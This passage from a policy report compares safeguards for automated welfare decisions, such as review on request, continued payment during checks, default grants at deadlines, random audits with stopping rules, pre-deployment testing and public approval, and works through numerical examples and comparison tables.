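Software can also make the decision first, with a person reconsidering it if the claimant asks. Britain now relies on this for most solely automated decisions, and New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development promises it for all the solely automated decisions it makes. Under its standard, the ministry must tell claimants who is accountable for each decision and how to challenge it. The route for challenges must be easy to use and separate from the contact point for general complaints about automation.

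Review on request uses little staff time because most people never ask for it. Each review may also work better than a routine check, because the claimant can point to the mistake. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of wrongful refusals when the claimant explains the mistake, but only 50% when they check every file. Review on request then corrects at least as many wrongful refusals as the routine check only if at least 62.5% of wrongly refused people ask for it. That is a high rate to expect among people who are ill, do not know the rules or assume that the computer must be right.

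Some of those who do ask will not get through. Ho and colleagues cite researchers who made 2,000 calls to American government offices in 2021 and found that fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a live person. Others may reach someone who doesn't properly reconsider the case. In its assessment of Britain's new rules, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations carry out meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

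Ho and colleagues also argue that individual appeals probably do little to make a whole system more accurate. An agency could learn from appeals if it looked for patterns in them, but Michigan was slow to do so when judges overturned its fraud findings. Unless payments continue during an appeal, claimants who win will have gone without the benefit while they waited.

### Paying while a person checks

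A human check does much less harm if the claimant receives payments while waiting for the result. People who already receive welfare or SNAP have this protection if they challenge a cut before the deadline. Supplemental Security Income, the American programme for disabled people with very little money, can also pay some applicants for up to six months while officials consider their claims. Applicants found not to be disabled do not have to repay the money.

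The cost of paying applicants during the check depends on which ones the agency pays. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 proposed grants were correct, so paying all those applicants means one week of wrongful payment for every 19 weeks of rightful payment, which seems worthwhile. Only 100 of the 1,000 proposed refusals were wrong, so paying all those applicants means nine wrongful weeks for each rightful one. But if the agency pays only the applicants in the 200 doubtful cases, 92 of which the software got wrong, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to one.

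Normally an agency saves money when it delays a decision. If it is already paying the claimant, each week of delay may cost it money instead. That gives managers a reason to finish the check, but possibly also to rush it.

The main danger of continuing payment during an appeal is debt. A SNAP household that keeps its benefit owes the difference if it loses, so a mother who is fairly sure she is right may still be afraid to ask for the money. The state could write off the debt for honest claimants, as with overpayments that its software causes. Continued payment also doesn't make the reviewer more accurate, so it only delays the loss of benefits for someone whom the reviewer wrongly refuses.

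### Granting a claim when the deadline passes

Deadlines often have little effect because the agency loses nothing by missing them. Sometimes the agency even penalizes the applicant for its own delay. Ho and colleagues describe a Missouri lawsuit over food aid. The state had refused people for not having an interview, although its offices were so short of staff that getting one was practically impossible. One centre had a queue out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. A federal court ordered monitoring of the state's progress in answering calls and offering interviews.

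Under a default grant, a claim succeeds if the agency has not decided it by the deadline. German public health insurers normally have three weeks to answer a request for treatment, or five if they need a medical opinion. If an insurer misses the deadline without giving a good reason, the request legally counts as approved. In 2020, however, Germany's Federal Social Court held that this approval only lets patients buy the treatment themselves and claim the cost back. That is little use to someone who cannot pay in advance, so a default grant of food aid would have to put money on the recipient's benefit card straight away.

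France applies a broader version, in which two months of official silence counts as agreement to many kinds of request. But the rule generally excludes requests for money, presumably because governments do not want to pay claims that nobody has examined.

Alaska missed the deadline for most SNAP applications in 2023. A rule that grants benefits by default after a missed deadline would have approved those applications without a decision. Many eligible families would have received benefits sooner, but so would some ineligible ones. During a surge in claims like the one in 2020, organised fraudsters could submit thousands of claims and wait for the deadline to pass. An agency could reduce both problems by checking identity first and making the grant provisional, so that staff can still examine the claim later.

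Officials can also defeat the rule by refusing doubtful claims on the last day, or by asking for another document to restart the time limit. Publishing the number of refusals in the final days would make last-day refusals easier to spot, and the law could limit the agency to one request for more information.

### Random audits with a stopping rule

An agency can also let the software decide and regularly audit a random sample of its refusals. The auditor should work from the original evidence and reach a decision before seeing the software's. The audit doesn't delay anyone's decision, so the agency can take the time to be thorough.

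A fairly small random sample can reveal a common fault. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 59 are right is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. This holds whether the software refused a few thousand people or a few million. Rarer errors need a larger sample. If only 1% of refusals are wrong, it takes 299 cases to have the same chance of including one.

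The agency also needs to decide in advance what result will stop the system. Stopping after a single error would be too strict, because with a sample of 59, a system with a 1% error rate would be stopped about 45% of the time. A better rule might be to check 200 refusals and stop if at least six are wrong. That would stop a system with a 5% error rate about 94% of the time, and one with a 1% rate less than 2% of the time.

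New Zealand's benefits ministry has a weaker version. Its standard requires regular monitoring, and managers must agree on how to do and fund it before the system starts. If the monitoring finds a problem, the ministry must either fix it as soon as practicable or bring people back into the process. But no particular error rate triggers this, and the software can keep running in the meantime if the responsible manager accepts the risk, even though claimants are the ones who would lose money.

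Random sampling can miss a fault that affects few people. If an error like the one in Arkansas's coding of cerebral palsy affected one refusal in 200, a sample of 59 refusals would have about a 26% chance of including an affected case. Auditors can take a separate sample for each condition or group they are worried about, but they may not know which ones to check. Audits are also less useful when there is no agreed right answer, as with the number of care hours a person needs.

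Even a clear audit result achieves little if the agency cannot act on it. If the agency dismissed its caseworkers when it bought the software, it cannot turn the software off without stopping benefits. Because an audit finds mistakes after people have been refused, the agency should also reopen earlier refusals that the same fault could have caused.

### Testing before use

Auditing cannot help the first people a bad system refuses, but testing the system before it is used might. Ho and colleagues call their proposal for such testing "evaluation as due process". They point out that nobody can apply the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* without measuring how often a procedure goes wrong. They therefore argue that American due process, administrative and procurement law already requires agencies, at least implicitly, to evaluate AI before using it. Courts have not gone that far. The cases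 so far have mostly concerned individual claimants' notices and hearings, and judges hesitate to order agencies to conduct studies.

The amount of testing would depend on what the software does. A program that turns scanned documents into text might need only an accuracy test and occasional spot checks. A chatbot would have to answer realistic questions from different kinds of claimants. Software that decides claims would need the most demanding testing, including bias tests, field experiments and ongoing comparison of its decisions with those made by people.

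Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure how well their staff do the same work as the software, since a 10% error rate is an improvement only if caseworkers get more than 10% of cases wrong. Agencies should also measure speed and whether claimants can understand and use the service. For example, an agency could run the software on real claims for three months without using its answers, then compare those answers with the caseworkers' decisions and with a careful review of the evidence.

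The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has shown that this kind of measurement is possible. In the 1970s the GAO tested the IRS's telephone help line and found about 87% of answers correct. The IRS disputed later audits and built its own testing system in 1988, which the GAO then found reliable. The IRS still checks a random sample of calls, and recent accuracy has been about 90%.

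In a 1989 IRS pilot, software guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and accuracy seemed to improve by 21%. But the GAO found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office would not fund more of it without further testing. A benefits agency therefore has to test the software both on its own and with staff using it.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to requiring tests only for AI. Agencies rarely test their human procedures this way, so the requirement could protect a bad manual system from a better replacement. In Missouri, for example, people lost food aid even though the state had not automated its interviews. Ho and colleagues suggest exempting small pilots that have proper safeguards, and letting an agency with no record of its staff's accuracy start measuring it at the same time as the software's.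 They would also put more weight on continued monitoring than on a long list of requirements before launch, partly because good results in a laboratory do not guarantee good results with real claimants.

Testing can also become paperwork. California requires an evaluation after large contracts for computer services, but Ho and colleagues found that the evaluation form uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the work was on time and within budget. A department could complete the form without learning how many eligible people the software had rejected.

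### Public justification and approval

Green, who doubts that reviewers can catch most errors, would require agencies to justify a system publicly before using it. An agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given the stakes:

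| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | Mostly or entirely people |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely people | Only people |

An agency could add an algorithm to the decisions marked "mostly or entirely people" only if research showed that it helped. The agency would also have to test any planned human oversight, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the software. Green is cautious about human review even for trustworthy algorithms, because too much review could make simple decisions worse.

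The second step is approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology and discuss it at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal and responds to comments. A court stopped Arkansas from using its home-care formula because the state had not given such notice.

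Canada requires departments to publish their impact assessments, but approval comes from officials and ministers. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, which draws on research in eight European countries, suggests involving claimants and caseworkers in the design. It also proposes a national ombudsman for algorithms and a public European register of systems. The register would include simple coded rules that the EU's AI Act leaves out. Including them is useful because simple rules caused much of the harm in Michigan and Australia.

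Public approval makes it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker later, because their own reasons are on record. It would also have forced Australia's government to explain income averaging. But a legislature can knowingly approve a harsh system, especially if it wants to cut spending and few of its voters claim the benefit. People who work irregular hours or are too ill to leave home are also unlikely to attend a council meeting. And an agency may use the approval to deflect criticism, much as agencies now point to the human who signs the decision.

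### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Effect on wrongful refusals | Effect on waiting | Who answers for mistakes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automating only decisions without discretion** | Leaves judgements to officials, but misses wrong facts and code | Shortens it for simple claims | Whoever wrote the rule | The fixed rule is wrong |
| **Duties that rise with the stakes** | Depends on the level | Lengthens it at high levels | The official or body that approved the system | The score understates the harm |
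| **Referring doubtful refusals** | Catches mistakes in unclear cases | Only doubtful cases wait | The reviewer, or the agency for the rest | The software is confident and wrong |
| **Review on request** | Corrects some of those that people challenge | No wait for the decision, but a wait for the correction | The reviewer | People do not ask or cannot get through |
| **Paying during the check** | Postpones the harm, but does not find mistakes | Makes it much less harmful | The reviewer | Claimants fear a debt |
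| **Granting at the deadline** | Prevents refusal through delay | Limits it | The agency that missed the deadline | Officials rush to refuse |
| **Random audits** | Find common faults after some people have lost out | None | Managers who must stop the system | Rare faults escape, or no staff can take over |
| **Testing before use** | Keeps out some bad systems | Delays the launch | Leaders who accepted the test results | The test is unlike real work |
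| **Public approval** | Can expose a bad rule early | Delays the launch | The body that approved it | The public or its representatives accept a harsh rule |

Many of these designs work better together because one can make up for another's weakness. Suppose a state used three of them for new food-aid claims, which would first require changing the federal rule that merit staff decide each case. Software grants claims without human review and proposes 1,000 refusals a month, of which 100 are wrong. It marks 200 of these refusals as doubtful, including 92 of the wrong ones.

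The 200 doubtful claims go to caseworkers, who spend half an hour on each and catch half of the mistakes. The state pays these households during the three weeks the check takes and does not ask honest ones to repay the money. The other 800 refusals take effect at once, but an auditor picks 200 of them at random and spends an hour on each. If at least six of those 200 are wrong, the software stops issuing refusals.

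| | A caseworker checks every refusal | The three designs together |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time each month | 500 hours | 300 hours |
| Wrongful refusals that caseworkers correct | 50 | 46 |
| Weeks that entitled people wait without money during checks | 300 | 0 |
| Payments during checks to people who do not qualify | $0 | About $26,000 |

The combination corrects slightly fewer mistakes but takes much less staff time and spares entitled people the wait. It also costs the state about $26,000 a month in payments to people who turn out not to qualify. If a coding fault raised the error rate among the confident refusals from 1% to 5%, the referrals and payments would not reveal it, but the audit would have a more than 90% chance of detecting it in the first month.

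Eight people a month would still be wrongly refused without a caseworker considering their cases, and they would have to appeal unless the auditor happened to pick those cases. The state could also send every refusal that depends on an open judgement to a caseworker, however confident the software was. It would need enough trained caseworkers to take over all the refusals if the software failed an audit, because otherwise managers would have a strong reason to keep using it.
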